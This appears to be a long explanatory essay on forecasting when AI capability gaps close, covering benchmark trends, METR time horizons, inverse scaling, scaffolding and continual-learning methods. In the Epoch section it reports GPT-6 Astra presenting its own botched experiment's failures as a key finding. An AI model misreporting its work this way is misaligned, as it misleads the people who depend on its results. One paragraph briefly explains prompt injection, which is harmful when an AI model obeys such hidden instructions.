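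Two scores aren't enough to estimate an error bar, because a straight line passes exactly through any two points, whatever the scatter around the trend. Small errors in the scores also change the forecast a lot. If GPT-4o's score was three points too low and GPT-5's three points too high, the straight-line forecast is 15 months instead of ten. If the errors ran the other way, it is seven. Two points also can't show whether the improvement was steady or came in one jump when reasoning models appeared in between.

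With scores for a dozen models, a regression would give a slope b and a standard error s for that slope. If D is the distance still to cover in log-odds, the gap closes within r years when the true slope is greater than D/r. Treating the uncertainty in the slope as a bell curve gives

P(closed within r years) = Φ((b − D/r) / s)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. For SPACE, D is 1.19 and b is 0.91 a year. Suppose a forecaster guesses, from the unevenness of progress on other tests, that s is 0.4. The chance of reaching the human level is then 24% within one year of August 2025, 78% within two and 90% within three. Doubling s to 0.8 changes these to 36%, 65% and 74%. The formula covers uncertainty about how steep the trend is, but it assumes that the trend continues.

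### METR's time horizon

Percentage scores stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 100% on the security test ExploitBench, so later models can barely improve on either. METR, the nonprofit that studied research speed at Anthropic, developed a measure with no fixed maximum, based on the length of the tasks a model can do. The trend in METR's chart has become the best known in AI, and it bears directly on the claim that AI cannot carry out long projects.

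METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length t of each task. An AI agent then makes about six attempts at every task. METR fits the log-odds of its success to the length of the task:

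ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, so log₂ t = α/β. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes and GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. These figures describe how hard the tasks are for people, and the agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

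METR's original paper, from March 2025, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. METR revised its estimates in early 2026 with more long tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the update, puts the doubling time since 2024 at 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year. The post raises the concern that this might reflect the laboratories' focus on coding, but finds that growth in Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, also sped up in early 2024.

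METR then ran out of tasks hard enough for the newest models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, corrected from METR's first estimate of 14.5. METR's confidence interval for this model ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* says the interval was so wide because only 19 of the software tasks took people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May, METR added the last model in the public series, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

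In May 2026, AI could complete tasks that take a person 16 hours. If that length doubles every 3.5 months, it will reach a 40-hour week by about the beginning of October 2026 and a working month by spring 2027. With the older doubling time of seven months, the dates are February 2027 and spring 2028. METR's current tasks are too short to show which rate is right, because the longest take about 30 hours.

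*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) identifies another problem with such projections. METR assumes in its formula that each doubling in length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The two statisticians instead estimated the relationship from the data, and their model predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

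This doesn't undermine the exponential growth in METR's data, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute. But nobody knows how difficulty for AI changes with task length beyond 30 hours. If month-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than day-long ones, the horizon could jump from a day to a month with little improvement in the models. If difficulty rises steeply, the horizon could stop growing even while the models keep improving.

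### The argument over sigmoids

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that grows exponentially at first and then levels off. METR considered fitting one but decided against it because the growth had shown no sign of slowing. With data from only the early part of such a curve, small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the final level.

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the slowdown had already begun. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. However, they had fitted the sigmoid to minimise this error, while METR had minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives old models with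 short horizons much more influence. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a mechanism in a second model, which multiplies the underlying language model's ability by a boost from training it to reason, with a separate sigmoid for each. In this model, growth in the underlying ability slowed after November 2024, and growth in the boost from reasoning would slow after June 2026. Overall progress can look exponential for a long time if a new technology takes off whenever an old one levels off. They concluded that continued exponential growth requires further breakthroughs as large as reasoning. They presented this as a plausible alternative to METR's forecast, not a refutation of it.

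The single sigmoid failed eleven days after the date on the paper, when METR added Claude Opus 4.6. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the curve's inflection point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that fits GPT-5 closely can't rise much above four and a half hours. Even the low end of Opus 4.6's confidence interval was higher, at about five hours, although METR had by then changed its set of tasks, so the comparison isn't exact. The old exponential was also too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's horizon gives only about four hours by February 2026, and doubling every 3.5 months gives seven and a half.

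This is weak evidence about the two-sigmoid model, because that model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, after the public series ended. The speed-up that METR later found at Anthropic is stronger evidence against a plateau.

Scott Alexander used the Wharton paper as his main example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* on Astral Codex Ten. He agrees that all exponential growth must end, as an epidemic does when it runs out of people to infect. The airspeed record levelled off at about 3,500 km/h when its last technology reached its limit and nobody would pay for another. But he objects that forecasters tend to place the slowdown at the time they are writing. Official forecasters kept predicting that solar installations would level off, and the United Nations kept projecting that declines in countries' birth rates would slow, while both trends continued.

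Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will bend is to understand what drives it. A forecaster who claims to understand this should be able to say how fast data centres will grow and algorithms will improve. Without that understanding, he applies the waiting-time rule to the trend itself. He dates the start of AI's scaling era to 2019, which makes the trend seven years old, so the chance that it ends within two more years is 2/(2 + 7), or 22%.

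That figure depends on which trend he means. The 3.5-month doubling was about two years old when METR's update confirmed it in early 2026, so by the same rule it had an even chance of ending within another two years. The probability that AI will keep improving can be quite different from the probability that it will keep improving at the current speed, and a forecast's date usually depends on the second.

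Critics of extrapolation object that the waiting-time rule has no causal account either. Nobody who knew about children would apply it to a child who has grown six centimetres a year for ten years, because the child will not grow for another ten. People also know a good deal about AI, including which chips are on order and roughly what the next training run will cost, so a forecaster rarely has to treat the trend as unexplained. The rule is useful mainly as a check on confidence. It gives a seven-year trend a 22% chance of ending within two years, so a forecaster who says 90% needs to know something that justifies the higher figure.

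*METR Time Horizons* makes the kind of argument that Alexander asks for. It predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the computing budget. A company can quickly multiply its spending on a new method while that spending is small, but once the method accounts for much of the budget, further growth requires a larger budget. The argument explains both the faster pace and why it might not last, and evidence could prove it wrong. So far the evidence from Anthropic goes against it, possibly because AI's own contribution to research has since grown.

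### Scores that overstate closure

Test scores can rise to the human level while the deficit remains. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares some AI training to preparing a student narrowly for the SAT. A developer who wants a better spatial-reasoning score can generate thousands of puzzles like those in the test and train a model on them. The model may then get good at the puzzles without getting much better at reading a floor plan. How fast its scores rose would measure how hard the developer worked on that test, and the developer might stop once the score looked good.

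Contamination is a cruder problem, in which test questions get into the training data. If a model can solve 60% of the questions unaided and has also memorised the answers to a random quarter of the whole test, it will score 70%. If questions keep leaking, scores can rise even when the models' ability doesn't. Some tests have other faults. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had recently reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed, and couldn't judge the other four because too little information about them had been published.

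Even a sound test may omit what makes a job difficult. METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, since they come with full instructions and a program can grade the result. When METR graded work as a whole instead of by program, the agents did substantially worse. METR also compares its tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the project. This is a serious omission for continual learning, because that deficit concerns what an employee gains after the first weeks. A model could have a time horizon of several days and still be no better in its sixth month on a job than in its first.

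Epoch AI compared benchmark scores with real work by giving models tasks from its own office, such as designing a graphic, planning an experiment and drafting a short research article. Staff graded the results against the standard they expect of employees. Hong and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. The staff would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. For instance, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so small that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test.

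In the November round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the successors of the October leaders. The two new models were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, but on Epoch's own tasks Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%. None of the six models in the study met the employee standard on any task. They tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

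Anyone who extrapolated only the index would have expected the two models to be equally useful at Epoch. A single score can also hide uneven abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits an earlier version of the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. If a job depends mostly on a model's weaker subject, the combined score will overstate progress towards doing that job.

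Epoch's tasks aren't a final measure of real work either, because they come from one research organisation and other employers' tasks can reverse the ranking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although that model did badly at software engineering. For a forecaster, scores on work that resembles the job in question are a better guide than an average over whatever benchmarks are available, even if the average produces a smoother line.

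Tests of real work are harder to extrapolate. Hong and colleagues say a task would need a score of 100% before a firm could safely hand it over, but a straight line in log-odds never reaches 100%. A forecaster would have to use a lower threshold, such as work that a manager accepts without changes nine times out of ten. Removing a solved task from the set also lowers the average score, so progress looks slower just when part of the gap has closed. Epoch, for example, removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and staff now partly automate that work.

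### How much weight a trend deserves

A trend is most reliable when models from several developers lie close to it and the human level is well inside the range the test can measure. The questions should be new to the models, and success on them should predict success at the work. It also helps if the trend has lasted longer than the forecast extends. METR's chart met the first of these conditions well for horizons up to a few hours, so it was a reasonable guide to how soon agents would manage a two-hour coding task, but it is a much weaker guide to when they could do a month's office work.

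The SPACE trend deserves little weight. It rests on two models from one company, and it extends the log-odds line 16 months beyond only 15 months of data. By the waiting-time rule, even a well-measured trend of that length has slightly less than an even chance of lasting long enough. The two scores can't support a prediction of the particular month, but they do show that the deficit was shrinking quickly with ordinary development, which makes a wait of several decades unlikely.

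Scores near zero are harder still to use, because they can stay flat while the underlying ability improves. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any one of them does. A system that gets each step right half the time will finish 0.1% of projects. Raising its success rate on each step to 70% raises the share of projects it finishes to only 3%. Another 20 points, to 90%, raises that share to 35%. A forecaster who saw only the share of finished projects would have expected little progress just before it rose sharply. Scoring the steps separately would give an earlier warning.

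Something like this may be happening in freelance work. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, on which human judges rate an AI agent's work at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out and that Fable 5 later scored 15.8%, helped by better scaffolding. That gain covers 28% of the distance from 2.5% to 50% when measured in percentage points, but 54% when measured in log-odds. The two scales imply very different dates for reaching 50%, and there are too few scores to tell which gives the better forecast.

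Tests with a guessing floor have the same problem. Models scored just above chance on IntPhys 2, the test of intuitive physics, so a gain of a point or two could be luck, and there is no trend to extrapolate. Flat scores can also rise abruptly. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a complex board game in which models seemed to struggle to learn from experience. Epoch AI now reports average scores above the median human's, starting with GPT-6 Astra.

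A score stuck at zero is therefore weak evidence that a gap will last, and no evidence that it is about to close, since a system that entirely lacks the ability would also score zero. Forecasting whether a gap like continual learning will close, when GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it, requires looking at why the systems fail.

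## Whether scale or scaffolding reaches the cause of the failure

A model may score zero because it lacks an ability, because it misread the question, or because its training data contained nothing like that question. A forecaster can look for the cause by asking four questions, roughly in order of how much effort they take to answer.

| Question | Answer that raises the closure probability | Answer that lowers it |
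|---|---|---|
| Does the failure shrink as models get bigger? | Yes, steadily and in several developers' models: a large rise | No, or it grows: a small fall, because such trends often reverse |
| Does a prompt, a tool or another input format remove it? | Yes, on fresh examples: a large rise, and if the workaround counts, the gap may already be closed | No, after many serious attempts: a moderate fall |
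| Is there data or feedback that could teach the skill? | Yes, and it is cheap to check: a large rise | Feedback is rare, slow or disputed: a moderate fall |
| Does a theorem forbid it? | No: almost no change | Yes, for the whole system with its tools: a fall to nearly zero. For the bare model only: almost no change |

### Failures that grow with the model

Tasks on which bigger models do worse are the clearest sign that scaling can miss the cause of a failure. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) reports on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find such tasks, which awarded prizes to 11 of its 99 submissions. People find these tasks easy. In one, the model has to repeat a sentence that contains a spelling mistake. Small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones tended to correct it. In another, the model sees ten bets in which the good bets happened to win and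 the bad ones to lose, and then has to judge whether a bad bet that won was a good decision. Small models guessed, but larger ones followed the accidental pattern and said it was.

Most of these trends did not last. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. As size increased, performance kept falling on only four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier, distracting task that medium-sized models can do but only large models can ignore. When they added one worked example to the prompt, performance no longer kept falling on any of the remaining four tasks.

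An upturn in performance with scale doesn't necessarily mean that a gap has closed. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six tasks, including the one with the spelling mistakes, PaLM's larger versions still did worse than its small ones. They could test GPT-4 on only some of the tasks. It improved on three but did badly when it had to give a famous quotation a new ending. On the task about lucky bets, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 100%, after scores had declined across several earlier models.

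McKenzie and colleagues also used the causes of the failures to predict which would persist. They thought larger models could overcome distracting tasks and misleading examples, but they expected prompt injection to keep getting worse with scale. In prompt injection, a model obeys instructions hidden in text it was only supposed to process. Training did nothing to separate a user's instructions from other text, so more of the same training would not help, though a different kind might.

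Those results are old, but Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, still found failures that get worse as a model reasons for longer. The old prize tasks showed little of this, so the team wrote new ones. In one, the model has an apple and an orange, reads some irrelevant probabilities and has to say how many fruits it has. As reasoning grew longer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%, and DeepSeek R1's fell from 70% to 30% when there were five distractions. On a grade-prediction task, a few worked examples removed the problem for nearly every model.

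Newer studies of model size have similar results. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examines 375 cases in which a smaller image-reading model beat a larger one. Step-by-step reasoning erased the smaller model's lead in the median case, but the smaller model kept a clear lead in 96 cases. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which small open models average 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. These problems were selected because small models did better on them, which exaggerates the gap, and they make up only 4% to 11% of each benchmark.

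*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) finds that, on the same outputs, more capable models score better under a rule that grades yes-or-no predictions and worse under one that grades the whole range of a numerical forecast. The paper attributes the decline, which had not reversed in the leading models, to overcommitment. A forecaster who sees inverse scaling should therefore lower the probability that scaling alone will close the gap, but only modestly, because seven of the original 11 trends did not hold after a fivefold increase in compute.

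### Doubts about scaling alone

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. It found that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question was about whether scaling would be enough, not when AGI would arrive, though people often cite the figure as expert support for the view that AGI is a long way off.

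Scaling was the only route the survey asked about, so a respondent who thought that scaling would fail but that a new method would close every remaining gap by 2028 would still be among the 76%. The survey also asked about AGI, which requires all the gaps to close. If there are five gaps and scaling has an independent 80% chance of closing each, the chance that it closes all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Someone who thinks scaling will probably close any given gap should therefore still answer "unlikely".

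The 76% figure is the share of respondents who chose one of two answers, not a probability. It would be the same whether each of them put the chance of success at 5% or at 40%. The question gave no date and didn't define a current approach. For example, respondents could have seen the reasoning models that had appeared six months earlier as either a continuation of scaling or a departure from it. The survey is fair evidence against expecting bigger training runs to be enough, but it should make little difference to an estimate of the probability that a given gap closes by 2030 by any route.

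### Prompts, tools and other scaffolding

Results on BIG-Bench Hard show how much a change of prompt can improve a model's performance. BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 language tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains that the Hard subset consists of 23 tasks on which no reported model had beaten the average human rater. In 2022, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tried these tasks again with prompts that showed the model how to write out its reasoning before answering. Without further training, PaLM passed the human average on 10 of the 23 tasks and OpenAI's Codex on 17.

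The models evidently had more ability than direct questions brought out. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* supports this, because worked examples with invalid reasoning helped about as much as valid ones. The prompt mostly got the models to write intermediate steps, and can't have been teaching them logic.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) suggests that such gains are most likely when a large model is given a hard task that takes several steps, and scores on that task have barely risen with model size. So a flat scaling curve can mark a task where a better prompt would help most, even though it looks like evidence of a lasting gap. However, BIG-Bench Hard made deficits look more fully closed than they were. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduces a harder successor, notes that some of the old tasks had shortcuts. In a task about naming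 shapes from drawing commands, the answer was "triangle" whenever there were three line commands.

To compare such additions with scaling, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed them in training compute. If a model trained with compute C scores as well with the addition as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, then

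compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Toolformer is a small model that can call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several tests although GPT-3 had used more than 20 times as much training compute, so on those tests tool use was worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase, and the extra training typically cost under 1% as much as the original training. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a fivefold gain is worth 14 months of growth and a 20-fold gain about 26 months. These gains are rough lower bounds that Davidson and colleagues calculated from other people's experiments, and many apply only to one kind of task. Some techniques also make the model much more expensive to run, by about 80 times in the case of one coding agent.

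More recent measurements seem to disagree about how much scaffolding matters. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared public entries on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. For models that appeared with more than one scaffold, the median gap between the best and worst results was 15.6 percentage points, and the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 29.8. But different teams built these entries between 2023 and 2025, with different amounts of effort. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives a range of 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only about four for the much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5.

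Experiments that hold more conditions fixed find that the scaffold has a smaller effect on success. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points but could change the tokens used per solved task by a factor of 40. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports on three open-weight models, each run in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%.

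The choice of scaffold still matters on other tests. Choosing the best scaffold improves scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 about as much as choosing the best model, according to *How good is your harness?*. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues examined tests ranging from web browsing to scientific programming and found that switching scaffold sometimes cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. The same switch could also help one model and hurt another.

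These differences make sense if a scaffold helps mainly by providing something the model lacks. Every scaffold in the SWE-Bench Pro experiment let the model run commands, and a capable model can do most of the rest itself. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when its settings preserved its earlier reasoning. Scaffolding should therefore raise the closure probability most when somebody can name the missing part, such as memory or a calculator, and software can provide it.

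### Perception in the ARC puzzles

Sometimes a model fails because the question is in a form it can't read well. *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, an essay from December 2024, describes an experiment on the coloured grids of ARC-AGI-1. The essayist took 39 puzzles that the model o1-mini had solved and enlarged them by duplicating every row and column. The rule to discover stayed the same, and a person would hardly notice the difference, but o1-mini solved only eight of the enlarged versions.

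Language models usually receive these grids as a string of digits. Two squares that touch in the picture can be 60 tokens apart in the text, and the distance grows with the size of the grid. In separate tests, grid size didn't affect how hard people found a puzzle. But models before o3 struggled once a puzzle's examples contained more than about 512 squares, while o3 coped with up to roughly 4,096. Most puzzles have around 1,024, so the first model to handle that many would appear to have suddenly learned to reason.

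Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, separated perception from reasoning more carefully in models that read images. They had a model describe each picture without seeing the others, so that the descriptions couldn't give away the rule. A model then solved the puzzle with the help of the descriptions, and did much better than with the pictures alone. When a strong model wrote the descriptions and a weaker one did the reasoning, the pair came close to the strong model's score. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of the failures to perception.

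Khoja and Hiscott mention a similar result for Raven's matrices, a visual intelligence test on which top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the problems as text. But *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025) concludes that accuracy on ARC-style puzzles overstates models' abstract reasoning when they read the puzzles as text and understates it when they see them as images.

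In early 2024, a forecaster who thought the ARC failures showed that models "cannot reason" might have expected to wait for a new paradigm, whereas one who thought models were losing their place in long grids would have seen a problem for ordinary engineering. The gap closed that December. Testing the same problems in a different format takes an afternoon, and it is worth doing before basing a forecast on the name of a deficit.

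### Data and feedback

The right training data can close a gap that scaling would take years to close. InstructGPT, an early relative of ChatGPT, was trained on examples of people following instructions and on human ratings of its answers. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this improved instruction following by more than a 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, and that it took about 0.3% of the compute used for the original training. With compute growing fourfold a year, scaling alone would have taken about six years to produce the same improvement. The same training brought no gain on many other language tests.

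The same pattern appears in mathematics over a longer period. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score a model can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, that score barely changed from one generation of models to the next, which suggests that later models improved on them mainly by using more compute. In mathematics, the score kept rising. A likely reason is that a program can check a mathematical answer, so developers can produce unlimited, reliably marked practice material.

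Some gaps persist only because nobody has made the effort. Khoja and Hiscott observe that in 2025 the voice models of Sesame AI, a small start-up, were far better than those of the leading laboratories. Better labelled recordings and known methods would probably have closed much of the gap in hearing and speech. In such cases a forecaster should put the chance of closure high, but the date depends on when a large company decides to work on the problem.

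### What a theorem can forbid

Sceptics like proofs that a language model cannot do something, because more data and computing power can't overturn them. The best-known ones concern how many steps a transformer can take in sequence. Each layer works on all the tokens at once, and the number of layers is fixed, so the model has the same number of steps to produce one token whether the input is ten words or ten thousand.

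In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a single pass of this kind, with realistic limits on numerical precision, can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve. This class of problems, called TC⁰, includes multiplication and sorting. If TC⁰ is smaller than another class called NC¹, as most complexity theorists believe, then a single pass cannot follow five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps.

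Written steps remove this limit. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so the model can compute it in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in later work that a number of written steps proportional to the length of the input is enough for problems like the cups. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the length, the steps add little.

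Even for a single pass, the theorem shows only that each model fails beyond some length. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten rounds of this and a million take 20, so a model with enough layers could in principle handle any series a person is likely to set.

Tools weaken the conclusion further. A model that can write and run a five-line program can follow a million swaps without tracking any cups itself. The theorem still holds for the bare model, but the forecast is about a system that includes the computer. More generally, Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that a language model with an external memory it can read and write can simulate any computer program.

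A limit on every possible computer would still apply to a system with tools, but it would presumably apply to people too. In 2020 Jeremias Knoblauch and colleagues proved that a learner which never forgets must in effect remember everything it has seen, and that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves large cases in reasonable time. Human employees have imperfect memories and still improve at their jobs. The theorem rules out a perfect continual learner, but the trial in twenty offices does not require one.

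The lack of a theorem proving that a model can't solve a problem is weak evidence that the deficit will be closed. Even if some setting of the weights would solve the problem, training may not find it, and for most deficits finding it is the main difficulty.

### Why new training overwrites old

A model with two weights is enough to illustrate why weight updates fail at continual learning. The model multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Its weights are (1, 1), and it has learned to answer 2 when the inputs are (1, 1). Now it has to learn to answer 3 when the inputs are (1, 0). The second input is zero, so training changes only the first weight, which rises to 3. The model now gets the new answer right, but it answers 4 instead of 2 when the inputs are (1, 1).

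The weights (3, −1) would get both answers right, so the model had enough capacity for both facts. The new example alone did not favor that solution, but training on the two examples together would have led to it, which is why developers mix old material with new when they update a model. This gets expensive when the old material is most of the internet.

How much a model forgets depends on how much the new fact overlaps with the old one. If the new inputs had been (1, −1), training would have moved the weights to (2.5, −0.5), which gives 3 for the new question and still gives 2 for the old one. The two sets of inputs are at right angles, so training on one doesn't change the answer to the other. Larger networks can fit more facts at right angles to each other.

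*What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an online essay, argues that researchers overestimated catastrophic forgetting because they studied small networks. Wider networks forget less, and broad earlier training reduces forgetting further. Often the old knowledge survives inside the network and only the last layers have lost access to it, so a little retraining recovers it. Developers also train every language model in stages on very different material, which would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. Scale therefore seems to reduce forgetting, although the news site Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more.

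*What are the real problems of continual learning?* places the remaining gap in how well old and new learning support each other, rather than in forgetting. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster and understands the earlier ones better for it. Language models do this much less than one would expect from the enormous amount of training they get. If that is right, solving forgetting would remove the oldest obstacle to continual learning, but models still wouldn't learn like an experienced employee.

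### Notes and long context as a substitute

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks researchers are wasting their time on the problem. He calls it "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that clever people can't leave alone, and expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning, according to Transformer. On this view, the model's weights can stay frozen. After each task, the model writes short notes that always stay in its context and longer documents that it can search during later tasks.

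Suppose a model keeps its notes in a context window of a million tokens, and the current task needs half of them. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the other half fills up in 50 working days. The office trial lasts about 130. To get through it, the model would have to limit the notes it keeps in context to about 3,800 tokens a day, or a few pages, and move the rest into searchable files. That seems feasible. Each new release could also inherit the notes and condense them.

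Writing good notes is harder than storing them, since the model has to judge what a fresh copy of itself won't know. But developers can train this skill directly. One copy of a model can write notes after a task, and another copy can use them while attempting both similar and unrelated tasks. Developers can then reward notes that improve the second copy's results, with a penalty for length. The laboratories already train models to summarise their own long sessions, which is nearly the same skill. Office work with clear outcomes would provide suitable feedback, though a manager's taste is harder to score.

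The main objection is that notes only let a model recombine what it already has. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning from context probably works within the concepts that training built into the weights, whereas changing the weights could form new ones. Patel makes the same point about physical skill with his example of a saxophone student.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Google researchers had a model learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very little written material, one after the other from text in its context. When the second language was introduced, the model lost most of its ability to translate the first. Adding layers that kept updating their weights almost restored the original performance.

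However, recombination can achieve a lot. Models with frozen weights have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and few office jobs require concepts as new as those. Much of what a new employee learns in six months can be written in notes, such as who approves what, which client hates phone calls and why the last redesign failed. Plain context also did at least as well as dedicated memory software on Continual Learning Bench, though the gains were modest. The objection is stronger for jobs like that of Patel's video editor, which depend on judgement that nobody has managed to write down.

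### Memory that changes its own weights

Google's Titans, from the end of 2024, tries to connect the context to the weights. It adds a small memory network to the main model. As text comes in, the memory tries to recall what should go with it, and the size of its error measures how surprising the text is. The memory then adjusts its own weights:

new M = (1 − α) × old M + S

new S = η × old S − c × gradient of the error

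M is the memory's weights and S is the current adjustment. The number α sets how much the memory forgets, η how long the effect of an earlier surprise lasts, and c how strongly a new surprise changes the adjustment. During its original training, the model learns how to set these numbers for different inputs. The main model stays frozen in use, so a bad update can't damage its general knowledge. After extra training for the purpose, Titans answered over 90% of questions correctly in a test of combining facts scattered through a million tokens.

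Nested Learning, by the same researchers, extends this from one memory to several. Their design, Hope, places several blocks between the context, which changes with every token, and the weights, which never change. Some blocks update often and others rarely, so new information can move gradually from the fast blocks to the slow ones. The Manchu and Kalamang result came from a version of Hope built on an existing Llama model. That version also beat learning from context on tests that required learning new categories without losing the old ones.

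Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea behind Nested Learning already existed and that it probably just makes a model forget a little less. People still have to supply neatly packaged training data and decide which part of the system should update when. In Liu's view, a human-level learner would have to gather its own data from whatever happens to it, work out what problem it is facing, and fit the new knowledge in with the old. It is also hard to tell which part caused a mistake when several are learning at once. Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher on Nested Learning, said he doubted it was enough.

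Liu's criticism applies directly to the office trial, because lessons in an office don't come sorted into packages. The models tested were also small. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters and the largest Hope model built from scratch had 1.3 billion, compared with an estimated trillion for the Gemini 3 Pro of late 2025. Providers also keep costs down by serving many customers from one set of weights, which they couldn't do if every customer's model were different. That expense matters less in the trial, where the AI may cost as much as the person it competes with. Titans and Hope show that a model can usefully change its weights while in use. This raises the chance of closing the gap that way only a little until somebody shows the same thing in a large model over months of unsorted work. Notes and longer context look like the more likely route by 2030 for a test that accepts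 workarounds.

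## From several kinds of evidence to one probability

The rules of thumb for waiting times and research effort gave continual learning anywhere from a 6% to a 67% chance of closing within three years. To get from several kinds of evidence to one usable estimate, a forecaster can work in this order:

1. Fix the definition, including the test, the threshold and the date.
2. Take a starting probability from similar past cases or from the waiting time.
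3. Adjust it for any trend in scores and for the likely cause of the failure.
4. Compare the result with forecasts by people who know the field, and move some way towards them if they differ.
5. Report a range and name the input that drives it.

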